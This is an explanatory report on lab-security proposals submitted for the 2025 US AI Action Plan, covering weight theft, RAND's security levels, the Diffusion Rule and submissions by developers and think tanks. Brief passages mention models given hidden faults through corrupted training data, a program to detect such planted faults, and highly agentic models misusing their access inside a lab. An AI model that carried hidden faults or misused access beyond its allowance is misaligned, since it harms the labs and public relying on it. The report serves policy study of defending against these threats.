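# Lab security proposals to the 2025 US AI Action Plan, and what the plan adopted

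## What lab security means and how the government came to ask about it

Lab security is the protection of a frontier AI developer against theft, spying, sabotage and disloyal staff. A frontier developer, or lab, is a company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what its planned AI Action Plan should contain. Replies from developers, policy institutes and AI safety organizations included proposals for how the federal government could help secure the labs. The White House published the plan, "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", on July 23, 2025.

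### What there is to steal, and who might steal it

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts until the model performs well. Producing them takes chips, data and years of research. RAND (2024), an American nonprofit research organization, cited estimates of $78 million for training OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A thief who copies the weights pays none of this, and RAND put the cost of running the copy at under half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words. The copy also runs without the developer's monitoring or restrictions.

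A lab's other secrets are harder to protect than its weights. A model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit, takes up little space. Many researchers and engineers need to know it, and any of them could remember it after leaving. Much the same is probably true of training techniques. Training data often come from public websites or commercial brokers, so a lab has less exclusive control over them. RAND considered weights more practical to defend because they run to terabytes and most uses of a model do not require anyone to read the whole file, so it confined its report to them.

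Some attackers want to sabotage a lab rather than steal from it. Corrupted training data can give a model hidden faults, and an intruder could disable a computing cluster, the linked chips on which a lab trains its models. RAND excluded sabotage, so its findings cover only part of lab security.

RAND catalogued 38 ways to get at model weights, and attackers have already used the vast majority of them against other kinds of targets. Some of these methods take little skill. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device. The breach of the password manager LastPass began on an employee's personal computer, through a media program flaw that the vendor had patched more than two years earlier. Insiders already have access, and outsiders can recruit them through bribery or extortion, or get a chosen candidate hired. The experts RAND interviewed generally agreed that insiders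 were a significant risk.

State services can do all of this on a larger scale. RAND judged that eight of the 38 methods were likely to be feasible only for operations at the level of leading states. It also cited testimony in which the FBI director implied that China had more than 175,000 hackers. Intelligence agencies also reuse tools they have already paid for, so an additional target costs them little.

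There was little public evidence of thefts from frontier labs. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irretrievably, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French company Mistral in 2024. It argued that known cases understate the danger, because most advanced intruders go undetected for years and governments rarely disclose what they find. That is reasonable, but it also means outsiders could not check how large the state threat to labs was.

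Theft can also undermine export controls. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, partly on the reasoning that a rival short of chips will struggle to train frontier models. A rival that steals a model's weights can skip training. The controls would still limit how widely it could deploy the model, since serving millions of customers also takes many chips, but a military or intelligence service might need to run far fewer copies. Stolen training techniques would weaken the controls more slowly, by reducing the computing power a rival needs to build its own model.

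### RAND's five security levels

RAND graded security by the strongest attacker a system could probably withstand. Each of its five Security Levels (SL) includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacks the system can probably stop | Who might carry them out | Some of the measures RAND lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | Hobbyist hackers; experienced hackers attacking at random | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, basic staff training |
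| SL2 | Opportunistic professional attacks of moderate effort | Individual professional hackers; capable groups on low-priority jobs | Weights on servers only, never on local devices; outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Attacks by cybercrime syndicates or insiders | Well-known criminal groups, well-funded terrorists, disgruntled employees, industrial spies | Access to weights only through a restricted software interface; an insider threat program; two independent layers of security |
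| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | State-sponsored groups and many intelligence agencies | Confidential computing; hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | The leading states, in the handful of operations they rank highest | Weights on a completely isolated network, except in production use; protection equal to that for Top Secret material; eight independent layers |

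Moving from SL2 to SL3 requires adding protection against insiders, who RAND warned are among the biggest risks to a lab that stops at SL2. At SL4, a lab can no longer trust software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, and may have to change its data center setup. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep weights encrypted or isolated even while the chips are processing them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favored it as the next step, although it was not yet ready for production use in mid-2024.

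According to RAND, nobody could reach SL5 in 2024, and a lab that wanted to would probably need help from the national security community. This is the best reason for a company to raise security with the federal government. Commercial products and a competent security team provide much of the protection needed at the lower levels, but a private firm lacks secret information about what a foreign intelligence service is doing and much of the experience needed to resist it.

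For its security levels, RAND drew on interviews with 32 people, including 14 senior staff of frontier AI companies and six government security specialists. They largely agreed about SL1 and SL2. On SL4 and SL5, their views ranged from believing that the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker to believing that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some wanted to cut the number of employees with access to the weights to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or unworkable. RAND offered the levels as an aid to calibration and said they were neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, but in March 2025 some organizations asked for SL4 or SL5 by name.

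The labs do not publish their security levels, so outsiders can only estimate them. In the talk *Security*, Lisa Thiergart estimated that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, with perhaps a few of the most advanced starting on parts of SL4. This is one specialist's impression, not an audit. If it is about right, a typical lab could expect to stop opportunistic hackers, was still working on its defenses against insiders and organized crime, and was far from being able to stop intelligence agencies. According to the online essay *Securing AI from exfiltration*, the SL5 Task Force has since been building prototypes and trying to turn SL5 into a standard that companies can adopt. The essay also says that the labs' own security teams are looking for more protection that does not slow development.

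### The federal position in January 2025

The Biden administration addressed lab security in several separate measures. The broadest was Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, on the safe and trustworthy development of AI. Among other things, it required companies developing the most powerful models to report to the government how they protected their weights, both physically and against cyberattack. Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office.

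In a second measure, the White House's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated October 24, Joe Biden made it federal policy to protect the AI industry's intellectual property and infrastructure from foreign intelligence services, and to give companies government assistance where necessary. The memorandum lists research collaborations, investment schemes, insiders and cyber espionage as methods that rivals had used. It also singles out "critical technical artifacts", items whose loss would make it much cheaper for someone else to recreate or use powerful AI. The government committee that reviews foreign investments was to consider, where appropriate, whether a deal would give foreigners access to these artifacts.

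The memorandum set deadlines for agencies but gave the labs no new duties. It made the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department, the labs' main contact for voluntary model testing. The staff of the National Security Council and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had 90 days to recommend changes to the country's intelligence priorities that would help agencies better identify foreign threats to the AI sector. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, working with other departments, had 180 days to identify the critical points in the AI supply chain and list the most likely ways foreign actors could disrupt or compromise them. The 90-day deadline fell on January 22, two days into Trump's term. Biden had issued the memorandum to fulfill a section of his Executive Order 14110. Trump's AI order of January 23 did not mention the memorandum, but it told his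 advisers to review all actions taken under Biden's order and to change or withdraw any that conflicted with Trump's policy.

The most detailed security terms came a week before the change of government. On January 13, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency in charge of export controls, announced new controls on chips and certain closed model weights in *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025). The measure became known as the Diffusion Rule. According to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, it did not cover the weights of open-weight models, which anyone can download. It also exempted closed models less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model, even if their training had taken more than the rule's threshold of 10^26 computing operations.

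American companies, and those of certain allies, could keep controlled weights in data centers abroad if they met a set of security conditions, and arms-embargoed countries were off limits altogether. The full text is in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in an archive of AI policy documents. Some of the conditions were:

- The weights had to sit on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data.
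- Every interface that led to the weights, directly or indirectly, needed a limit on its rate of output. If an attacker could still extract the weights through it within six months, the operator had to narrow it to a simple and thoroughly reviewed channel.
- An accredited assessor had to certify every year that the data center met the security requirements of FedRAMP High, the strictest federal grade for cloud services that handle unclassified data.
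- The operator had to run an insider threat program, and to refuse unescorted access to anyone who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of an arms-embargoed country.

BIS also prohibited windows in the server rooms. Much of this resembles RAND's upper-middle levels. Dedicated devices and an insider threat program belong to SL3, and FedRAMP High belongs to SL4. But the conditions governed exports, so a lab that kept its weights on servers in the United States had no duty under the rule to guard them in any particular way. BIS also expressly left developers free to publish their weights.

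Labs never had to meet these terms. Companies were to comply with most of the rule from May 15, 2025, and with its security conditions on stored weights from January 15, 2026. On May 13, 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), a decision of May 12, 2026 by the audit office of Congress, found that the rule was still legally in effect, although the department was acting as if it had been rescinded.

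A BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 restored earlier license requirements for chips and put new limits on data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026). Gayed (2026) reported in an investment newsletter, *Commerce Repealed the AI Diffusion Rule (91 FR 74970)*, that this rule formally repealed the Diffusion Rule. Repealing the whole Diffusion Rule would also end the export control on weights. BIS's own announcement (2026) covered only remote access to chips and mentioned neither the Diffusion Rule nor weights.

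### The request for comments

Trump ordered the new plan on January 23, 2025, three days after taking office. The White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025) gave his science adviser, his special adviser for AI and crypto, and his national security adviser 180 days to submit a plan to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security. The order does not address lab security. Its deadline fell on July 22, a day before the White House published the plan.

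The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) ran the consultation. The request for information (RFI) appeared in the Federal Register on February 6 as the National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan* (2025). Anyone could respond, including companies, universities, state governments and private citizens, and the White House invited the general public to do so in *Public Comment Invited on Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025). Each person or organization could send one response of up to 15 pages by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on March 15.

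The RFI lists some twenty topics, from energy consumption to procurement, and invites comment on any other relevant matter. Lab security is not on the list, but it does include cybersecurity, national security and defense, export controls, and data security throughout an AI system's life, "to include security against AI model attacks". That last phrase could cover attempts to extract a model by querying it, though specialists also use it for attempts to trick or corrupt one. The notice does not mention weights, espionage or insiders. Respondents who wanted federal help against Chinese intelligence had to raise the matter themselves, though they could do so under several of the listed topics.

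OSTP wanted priority actions that would strengthen American dominance in AI and keep "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" from hampering private innovation. The notice faults Executive Order 14110 for imposing such requirements. Proposals for government help therefore had a better chance than proposals for new duties on the labs. Respondents also had to declare that their text contained no confidential business information, because the government might post it online and reuse it without attribution. This made it hard for a lab to support a request for better protection by describing its own weak points.

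OSTP released more than 10,000 comments on April 24, 2025.

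## What AI developers asked for in March 2025

Anthropic (2025), the developer of the Claude models, asked for more on lab security than OpenAI or Google did. Its March 6 submission contains eight requests under the heading "Dramatically improve the security of U.S. frontier labs", and its public summary lists lab security as one of six main areas. The company expected AI with the intellectual abilities of Nobel Prize winners as soon as late 2026 or 2027, and wanted the government to treat such AI as a critical national asset.

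Anthropic's main reason was to protect export controls. Countries denied advanced chips have an extra motive to steal models, and Anthropic warned that the theft of even one frontier model could significantly harm the whole system of controls. It gave no example of such a theft. A thief would still be short of chips, and a stolen model falls behind as newer ones appear. One theft would therefore reduce the US lead only for a limited time, though repeated thefts could cancel much of what the controls achieve.

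### Anthropic's eight requests

Four of the requests concerned intelligence. Anthropic wanted classified and unclassified channels between the labs and the US intelligence community (IC). It based this proposal on the information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs) that sectors such as banking and electricity already have. A company that detects an attack sends its ISAC the technical details, such as the intruder's malware or internet addresses, and the center warns the other members so they can look for the same traces. The unclassified channel could do this for AI labs. An agency could use the classified channel to tell a lab that a particular foreign intelligence service was targeting it and how that service had broken into other companies. Anthropic also wanted the channels to carry reports of malicious use of models, especially by foreign actors, which a lab can often see in its own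 records before anyone else does.

Anthropic also asked for faster security clearances for people in the industry. Lab staff would need these clearances to read classified warnings sent through the channels. The background investigation for a clearance would also screen some employees for ties to foreign intelligence services. But Anthropic gave collaboration with the government as its only reason, and none of the eight requests mentions insiders, whom RAND had counted among the biggest risks to a lab.

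Anthropic also proposed that frontier developers work with intelligence agencies, including those of the Five Eyes alliance (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand), to monitor what adversaries can do with AI. Lab researchers are well placed to judge what chips, data and techniques went into a new foreign model. They might also recognize their own methods in it, which would be a sign of undetected theft.

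Anthropic asked the government to make foreign AI development a top intelligence priority. Intelligence agencies assign their analysts and collection systems largely according to such priorities. Anthropic's stated aims were strategic warning and support for export controls, so the benefit to a lab's own defenses would be indirect. Biden's 2024 memorandum had already ordered a review of the government's intelligence priorities.

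Anthropic also asked the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, for new cyber and physical security standards for training clusters and for inference clusters, which run finished models for customers. An intruder in a training cluster could corrupt a model as well as copy it. Inference clusters are harder to isolate because customers have to reach them and a company may keep the same weights at many sites. A NIST standard is not binding by itself, but it would give labs and their customers a common description of adequate protection, which a contract or a law could later make compulsory.

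NIST's other task was to develop technical standards for confidential computing, which protects model weights during processing, when ordinary encryption does not. A lab releases the decryption key only after the hardware proves it is running approved software. The hardware then blocks even the machine's administrator from reading the weights. Common standards would help a lab combine processors, AI chips and network equipment from different makers without security gaps between them. RAND's experts had favored this technology, but it would not stop a rival from hiring a researcher who remembers how the lab trained the model.

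To give labs a reason to adopt such measures, Anthropic suggested making security requirements a condition of federal contracts for AI services. But the requirements would cover only systems that support federal deployments. A lab could in principle run its government service on well-guarded servers and leave its newest model weights on a less secure research cluster.

Anthropic's remaining request was for the Department of Energy and the Director of National Intelligence to study what advanced security requirements might become appropriate for "highly agentic models", which carry out long tasks on their own, to ensure sufficient control over them as well as their security. This goes beyond theft by people, because a model that works inside a lab's systems has some of the access of an employee and could misuse it. Anthropic did not elaborate, and a study was a modest step, as nobody had settled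 the requirements for this problem.

In its submission, Anthropic also asked for export restrictions on certain model weights. It cited lab security as a reason to build more power plants. It warned that if American electricity ran short, developers might train models or store weights in authoritarian countries that offered cheap energy, where they would be exposed to theft and coercion.

### What OpenAI, Google and the industry groups wanted

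OpenAI's submission of March 13, by its vice president of global affairs, Christopher Lehane (2025), has no section on lab security. Most of its requests on the subject were part of a proposed "voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. The Commerce Department would oversee the partnership, perhaps through a remodeled AI Safety Institute, as a single point of contact for the national security agencies. The partnership would give American AI companies tools and classified threat intelligence to deal with misuse of their models and with threats from hostile states, such as economic espionage by China. This is close to Anthropic's classified channel, though OpenAI did not explain what the tools would be. OpenAI also wanted the government to coordinate technical standards for safeguarding frontier models, but did not say whether the standards should cover theft.

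OpenAI asked for faster facility clearances, which could take a year or longer to get. Unlike a security clearance, a facility clearance covers a company rather than a person. OpenAI wanted one to build custom models for national security agencies, including some trained on classified data. The clearance would probably also help against spies, since a company generally needs one to keep classified information on its premises.

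OpenAI was most specific about weights when it discussed data centers abroad. It proposed keeping the Diffusion Rule's three tiers of countries, but putting more countries in the top tier and dropping the caps on how much computing power each could import. In exchange, data centers in top-tier countries could face security requirements. These might include bans on Chinese equipment and on ties to the military and intelligence services of China and other countries in the lowest tier, along with regularly updated controls on cybersecurity, model weights and personnel. Controls on personnel address the insider threat more directly than anything on Anthropic's list, but OpenAI, like the Diffusion Rule, applied them only to sites abroad. OpenAI was also less supportive than Anthropic of export controls on the weights themselves, writing that such controls, "if any", should not get in the way of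 spreading American models.

Google's *Response to the National Science Foundation’s and Office of Science & Technology* (2025), also dated March 13, covers lab security in a short paragraph at the end of a chapter on government use of AI. Google suggested joint research with the government on data center security, chip security and confidential computing, and pilot projects that build on the AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Joint research fits an immature technology better than the standards Anthropic wanted, because a standard written too early can lock in a poor design. It also suits Google, which designs AI chips and sells cloud computing.

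Google also wanted more threat sharing with industry, to help stop attacks on AI systems and attackers' use of AI. A roundup of the submissions by the online forum Just Security groups Google with two think tanks that wanted labs and the intelligence community to work together against threats including espionage. Google's own passage on threat sharing is vaguer and doesn't mention espionage or any agency. Google separately asked the Commerce Department and NIST to take the lead on guidelines for security protocols, alongside voluntary tests of models. None of this seems to have been a priority, since Google's public summary of the submission leaves out threat sharing and the joint security research.

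Google also used security as an argument against regulation. It asked the government to oppose disclosure rules that would reveal trade secrets or show adversaries how to get around a model's protections. Detailed public descriptions of defenses can help an attacker, but a company can also use this argument to hide weak security, and a confidential report to a regulator would avoid most of the danger.

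The Frontier Model Forum is an industry-supported nonprofit whose members at the time were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In its response of March 14, the Frontier Model Forum (2025) asked for federal support for the "science of AI security and safety", voluntary testing of models by government experts, and better information sharing on national security risks. It proposed no specific measure against theft, although one of its own programs works on securing frontier models. When discussing chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and the testing of models for such dangers, the Forum argued that the government has knowledge that exists nowhere else. It did not extend this argument to foreign espionage, where the same reasoning applies.

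TechNet, a lobbying network of technology executives, devoted a section of its March 11 letter to security. TechNet (2025) wrote that promoting American leadership in AI would be "meaningless" if adversaries could steal model weights or attack AI infrastructure. It wanted the administration and industry to substantially improve security at labs, data warehouses and data centers, develop confidential computing, and set up channels for warnings. It also wanted them to work together to track adversaries, including hostile foreign actors' energy use, which might reveal a large training cluster.

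Much of this resembles what Anthropic had sent five days earlier. TechNet also proposed that government and companies share "learnings and access, where appropriate", a phrase OpenAI used two days later. TechNet says it represents many leading AI developers, so its letter probably repeats some of their requests and should not count as independent support for them.

### Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and xAI

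Microsoft, Amazon and Meta each sent comments. In *Mapping the AI Ecosystem*, the Georgetown University student Rishi Dinesh compared the companies' submissions with the finished plan and reported no request from any of the three for help against theft or spying. A trade press summary, PYMNTS's *What Amazon, Meta, Uber, Anthropic and Others Want*, does not mention one either. Both accounts are selective and could have missed a short passage, but lab security was evidently not a main theme for these companies. According to Dinesh, Amazon wanted federal support for the science of testing models for national security risks. PYMNTS reported that Microsoft supported general measures to improve cybersecurity.

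Most of Meta's submission was about keeping open-weight models free of restrictions, according to *America crafts an AI action plan* in the technology newsletter Platformer. Theft matters less to a company that gives its weights away, although Meta still had unreleased models and training methods to protect.

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, may have sent nothing. It is absent from Dinesh's list of companies and from the 45 responses that Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka (2025), in *The People Have Spoken*, selected for close study at Harvard. That does not settle the matter, because the official archive, NITRD's *Comments Received in Response to*, contains 10,068 responses.

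### What the companies offered and wanted in return

No developer proposed a general duty to protect model weights on servers in the United States, which is unsurprising because the request for information had warned against burdensome requirements. The companies differed in what they would accept and what they wanted in return.

| Respondent | Voluntary or a duty | Who would bear the cost | What it wanted in return |
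|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Voluntary, apart from conditions in federal contracts | Government for intelligence, clearances, standards and the study; labs for their own defenses | No exchange proposed |
| Lehane, for OpenAI | Voluntary at home; possible requirements for data centers abroad | Government for tools and threat intelligence; otherwise not stated | Liability protection, relief from state law, easier access to federal contracts |
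| Google | Voluntary | Joint research, with no division of costs stated | No exchange proposed, but a separate request to override state law |
| Frontier Model Forum | Voluntary | Government for research and testing capacity | No exchange proposed |
| TechNet | Voluntary | Partly government, through tax relief | Federal rules that override state law |

Anthropic came closest to accepting an obligation. It wanted security conditions in government contracts, and it wrote that the government should require developers to test their models if evidence showed critical national security risks. Even so, *What AI companies want from Trump*, an article in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, found "nothing particularly stringent" in the submission. That is fair on lab security, because neither Anthropic nor any other company or group in the table proposed a minimum level of protection for every frontier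 lab or a date for reaching one.

OpenAI wanted the most in return. Under its voluntary partnership, the government would receive "learnings and access, where appropriate", and companies would get relief from state AI bills. Lehane counted 781 such bills already introduced that year. Participating companies would also be protected from liability and exempt from state rules on the security of frontier models. As an example, he cited SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to protect them against unauthorized access, among other things. Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed it in September 2024. A lab could therefore have avoided a binding duty to secure its weights by joining an optional program, and OpenAI did not say what security that program would require.

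OpenAI proposed to replace state rules with a voluntary arrangement, but the good reasons for having one federal rule support a national standard instead. States have no foreign intelligence services, and a lab with data centers in several states would gain little from meeting a different security standard in each. OpenAI argued that state laws help China because they are easier to enforce against American companies than against Chinese ones. The proposed exchange also pairs relief from state rules with warnings about threats, though the two have little to do with each other. An agency that knows of a Chinese operation against a lab can warn it whatever California's laws require.

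The White House could not have delivered the whole deal OpenAI proposed, because only Congress can override state law, as OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote. But the administration could begin sharing threat intelligence and speeding up clearances on its own authority.

TechNet proposed a similar exchange, in which companies and government would share information on national security threats and the companies would get federal rules that override restrictive state ones. It wanted a moratorium on state laws on frontier model development until national standards existed. Google also asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, but did not offer security cooperation in return. The six areas in Anthropic's summary do not include relief from state law.

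Anthropic and OpenAI also differed on federal procurement. Anthropic wanted to use it to raise security. OpenAI complained that FedRAMP approval for cloud services took 12 to 18 months, compared with one to three months in commercial practice, with "no clear evidence" that the process protected government data better. It proposed a faster route for AI tools. The criteria could include a facility clearance and a recent penetration test, in which outside specialists try to break in, and the company would have to address every flaw they found. Under the proposal, agencies could also temporarily waive full approval while continuing to monitor the service.

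These positions are compatible in principle, because a slow procedure is not necessarily a strict one. But officials under pressure to approve AI products sooner would find it hard to add security conditions at the same time. Anthropic itself wanted faster federal purchasing.

### Who should pay

TechNet made the most explicit financial requests. It asked for companies to be allowed to write off AI infrastructure investments faster for tax purposes, particularly investments that included tools for data security and compliance monitoring. Faster write-offs lower a company's tax bill in the early years, which moves part of the cost to the Treasury. TechNet also proposed tax credits, deductions or grants for companies that invest in AI safety research, transparency and similar work, and grants to startups and research institutions developing secure AI applications. It did not estimate the cost,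 and neither the Frontier Model Forum nor any of the three developers said what protecting a frontier lab would cost.

An obvious objection is that the labs were asking taxpayers to pay the labs' own business costs. Anthropic wrote that individual AI systems were already valued in the high billions of dollars, and owners of valuable property normally pay to protect it. Public money would go to some of the best-funded companies in the country, while their investors kept the profits. A lab that expected federal help might also delay its own security spending. Platformer complained more broadly that the big technology companies' submissions were long wish lists of risks they did not want to be liable for and laws they did not want to obey. OpenAI's proposal is especially open to that criticism because it combined federal help with freedom from state security rules.

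The reply is that no company can withstand a state intelligence service alone. RAND's assessment of SL5, the level meant for attacks by the leading states, supports this. A lab also cannot grant its own staff security clearances. Anthropic's point about export controls adds an economic reason. The country as a whole would bear much of the damage from a stolen model, so a lab that considered only its own losses would spend too little on security.

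The reply justifies some of the requests much better than others. Only the government can provide classified warnings and clearances, and both cost little compared with rebuilding a data center. Public funding makes sense for public standards and basic security research because every lab can use the results and no single company has much reason to pay for them. The case for tax breaks is weaker because a lab can arrange the measures at SL2 and SL3, such as outside security reviews, without secret intelligence. Lisa Thiergart's estimate suggests that most frontier labs still had some of this ordinary work to do.

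The damage to the country is as good an argument for requiring security as for subsidizing it. Governments often make companies pay for precautions that protect other people, and they could require frontier developers to reach a given level of security at their own expense. Anthropic's procurement proposal would do this in a limited way. A lab would have to pay for the required security before it could win the contract, but could recover some of the cost through the prices it charges the government.

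## What policy institutes and safety organizations asked for in March 2025

Several policy groups that responded to the White House wanted security requirements beyond what the developers had offered. Some proposed that labs accept these requirements in exchange for things they needed from the government, such as building permits, electricity or federal land. The Institute for Progress (2025), a Washington think tank on innovation policy, made the most detailed proposal of this kind in its March 15 submission.

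### Faster permits in exchange for security

The Institute for Progress blamed weak security on competition. It accepted that the leading developers took national security risks seriously, but said they were racing to build more powerful models. A company that spent enough to keep out China's best state-backed hackers could fall behind a rival that spent less. The institute called this a "clear market failure", in which every lab underinvested in security even though the public would benefit if they all invested more.

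Under this argument, even a lab that cares about the damage a theft would do to the country will hesitate to strengthen its security alone. Requiring every competitor to do the same would remove much of that problem, since no lab would fall behind by complying. Warnings and subsidies would only reduce it. However, the Institute for Progress gave no figures for how much strong security would slow a lab down, and the case for compulsion depends heavily on the size of that slowdown.

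Its solution was "Special Compute Zones", regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts, roughly the output of five large nuclear reactors and far more than any AI data center used in March 2025. Training clusters can go wherever there is power, so the government could choose places where building is easiest, such as federal land, where local authorities have little control, and retired coal sites, which already have large grid connections.

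An "AI Infrastructure Czar" would run the program. The government would use the Defense Production Act, which lets it put urgent orders ahead of others, to get gas turbines and transformers to the zones first. It would also shorten environmental reviews by using the emergency and national security provisions of existing laws, and help finance new power plants. In return, AI and computing companies would have to make security commitments. The Institute for Progress hoped this would make protection against foreign states "a sensible commercial decision".

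It proposed that the government adapt four existing standards for the most advanced sites and make them compulsory there. It warned that the standards were incomplete and not well targeted against the most sophisticated attackers. It did not list the gaps, but the standards' purposes suggest some of them.

| Standard | What it covers | What it leaves open at an AI lab |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-171 | Sensitive but unclassified government information on contractors' computers | It concentrates on confidentiality, so it does less against sabotage |
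| CMMC Level 3 | The top grade of a Defense Department program that checks contractors' security, with extra protection against state-backed hackers | It assumes fairly ordinary business networks, rather than thousands of chips that constantly exchange data |
| FedRAMP High | Cloud services that handle the government's most sensitive unclassified data | It would need extending from the cloud service to a lab's research systems |
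| FIPS 140-3 | Hardware and software that perform encryption | It does not help once an intruder or employee can read the decrypted weights |

The Institute for Progress therefore wanted federal specialists to work directly with the companies that build, operate and use these data centers. The specialists would help with security design, staff screening, monitoring, supply chains and penetration tests, and would pay for research where no good defense existed.

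The exchange would give the government leverage, because power and construction time limit how fast a lab can grow. It would also protect more than Anthropic's proposed conditions in federal contracts, because a condition on the training cluster would cover the newest models.

But a lab that built elsewhere would not have to meet the security commitments. Companies also copy finished weights to other data centers to serve customers, and the Institute for Progress did not say whether the commitments would apply to those copies. Sites of this size take years to build, so the first benefits would come late. And an administration impatient for data centers could speed up the permits and drop the security conditions, since the permitting measures work just as well without them.

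The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, also wanted to tie access to electricity to security. Its submission, *Recommendations for the U.S. AI Action Plan* (Van Beek, 2025), proposed giving AI companies privileged access to the power grid only if they took verifiable measures against foreign theft. A lab's own assurance would not be enough. This condition could cover much smaller sites than a 5-gigawatt zone. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2025), an advocacy group, proposed that labs leasing federal land for their infrastructure be required to accept regular penetration tests by the intelligence agencies.

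### A government cluster at Security Level 4

No AI training data center met RAND's SL4 in March 2025, according to the Institute for Progress. It wanted the Defense Department to build and run one that did, as a pilot. The government already had very secure data centers for classified work, but they were not built for the speed and scale of an AI cluster. Builders of AI clusters had optimized the chips, networks and cooling for performance rather than security. The pilot would try out access controls, monitoring and simulated attacks on a working cluster, and the department could also use it to develop AI for national security. The Institute for Progress thought SL4 was probably achievable within a few years with targeted investment.

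A pilot would make it easier to set a standard for something nobody had built, and it would produce the cost figures that the market-failure argument lacked. Its lessons about hardware would probably transfer to companies better than its lessons about people. The Defense Department can limit a facility to cleared staff and close it to the public, while a commercial lab recruits researchers worldwide and has millions of customers.

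Some of the necessary hardware did not exist yet. NVIDIA's latest chips offered confidential computing for a whole server rack, but the Institute for Progress considered the technology too fragile to cover a full cluster. An attacker with physical access could also open the equipment, or reconstruct secrets from the electromagnetic signals chips emit. The institute proposed a prize, run by DARPA or a Defense Department chip program, for tamper-resistant enclosures that would not noticeably slow the chips inside.

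The Institute for Progress also wanted a federal program for formal verification, in which engineers prove mathematically that software is free of certain errors. This eliminates whole classes of weaknesses instead of patching them one at a time. The work had been slow, taking five years for seL4, the small core of an operating system, but the institute expected AI to speed it up.

### Standards and critical infrastructure

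The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a nonpartisan research group, was more specific than Anthropic about the standards NIST should write. Its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) asked for standards for model weights equivalent to SL4 and SL5, and for research into the technology needed to meet them. It also asked for standards to protect algorithms and training data, which RAND's scale does not cover.

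Naming a security level gives companies and officials a target to check labs against. But an SL5 standard written in 2025 would have had to describe defenses that no lab had tried, so the request for research was at least as important as the request for a standard.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also paid more attention to sabotage than most respondents did. It wanted to expand TrojAI, a program run by the intelligence agencies' research arm to detect hidden faults planted in AI models, to cover defenses too. The institute also wanted the government to fund teams that would test models by attacking them at every stage from training to use.

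Its largest institutional proposal was to make AI and advanced computing a critical infrastructure sector. The federal government recognizes 16 such sectors, including energy, banking and water. Each has a lead agency that helps companies assess threats, offers technical help and coordinates planning between industry and government. The new sector would include AI developers, large cloud companies and chipmakers, with the Department of Homeland Security in charge. Intelligence agencies would prioritize finding out how foreign states were targeting it.

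The practical gain from a separate AI sector would be staff and plans devoted to dangers that a general technology sector can easily neglect, such as the theft of model weights. Membership in a sector does not in itself require a company to secure anything. A new sector would also add less than it may seem to, because information technology is already a critical infrastructure sector under Homeland Security, and the big cloud companies and many AI developers would fit there.

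Groups were still calling for the designation in 2026, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop, which wrote that it would unlock a range of federal services and tools. Americans for Responsible Innovation published a definition of an AI sector with four parts, which it called brains, brawn, building blocks and benefit delivery. The "brains" part includes frontier labs and their model weights. A definition limited to data centers could miss the developer's offices and research systems, through which an attacker can also reach a model.

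### Intelligence and simulated attacks

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy asked the government to test a threat-sharing program with AI developers before extending it to other computing companies. One of the two possible models it named was the Energy Department's Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP). An electric utility that joins CRISP installs a device at the edge of its network that sends data about its traffic to government-backed analysts. The analysts compare the data with what the government knows about foreign hackers, including classified intelligence, and send back warnings the utility can act on.

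The second was CyberSentry, run by the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of Homeland Security. CISA installs monitoring equipment in the networks of infrastructure companies that volunteer, and its analysts look for signs of known or suspected attackers.

With CRISP or CyberSentry, government analysts can find an intruder the company has missed, which the sharing centers Anthropic used as its model cannot do alone. But a lab would have to let the government see data from its network, possibly including information about customers.

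The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy also wanted developers to receive classified information and briefings on cyber threats. It suggested copying the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's Critical Infrastructure Intelligence Initiative. But people who hear a classified briefing cannot share the details with engineers who lack clearance, and those engineers may have to fix the problem. Briefings would therefore work best in combination with automated warnings.

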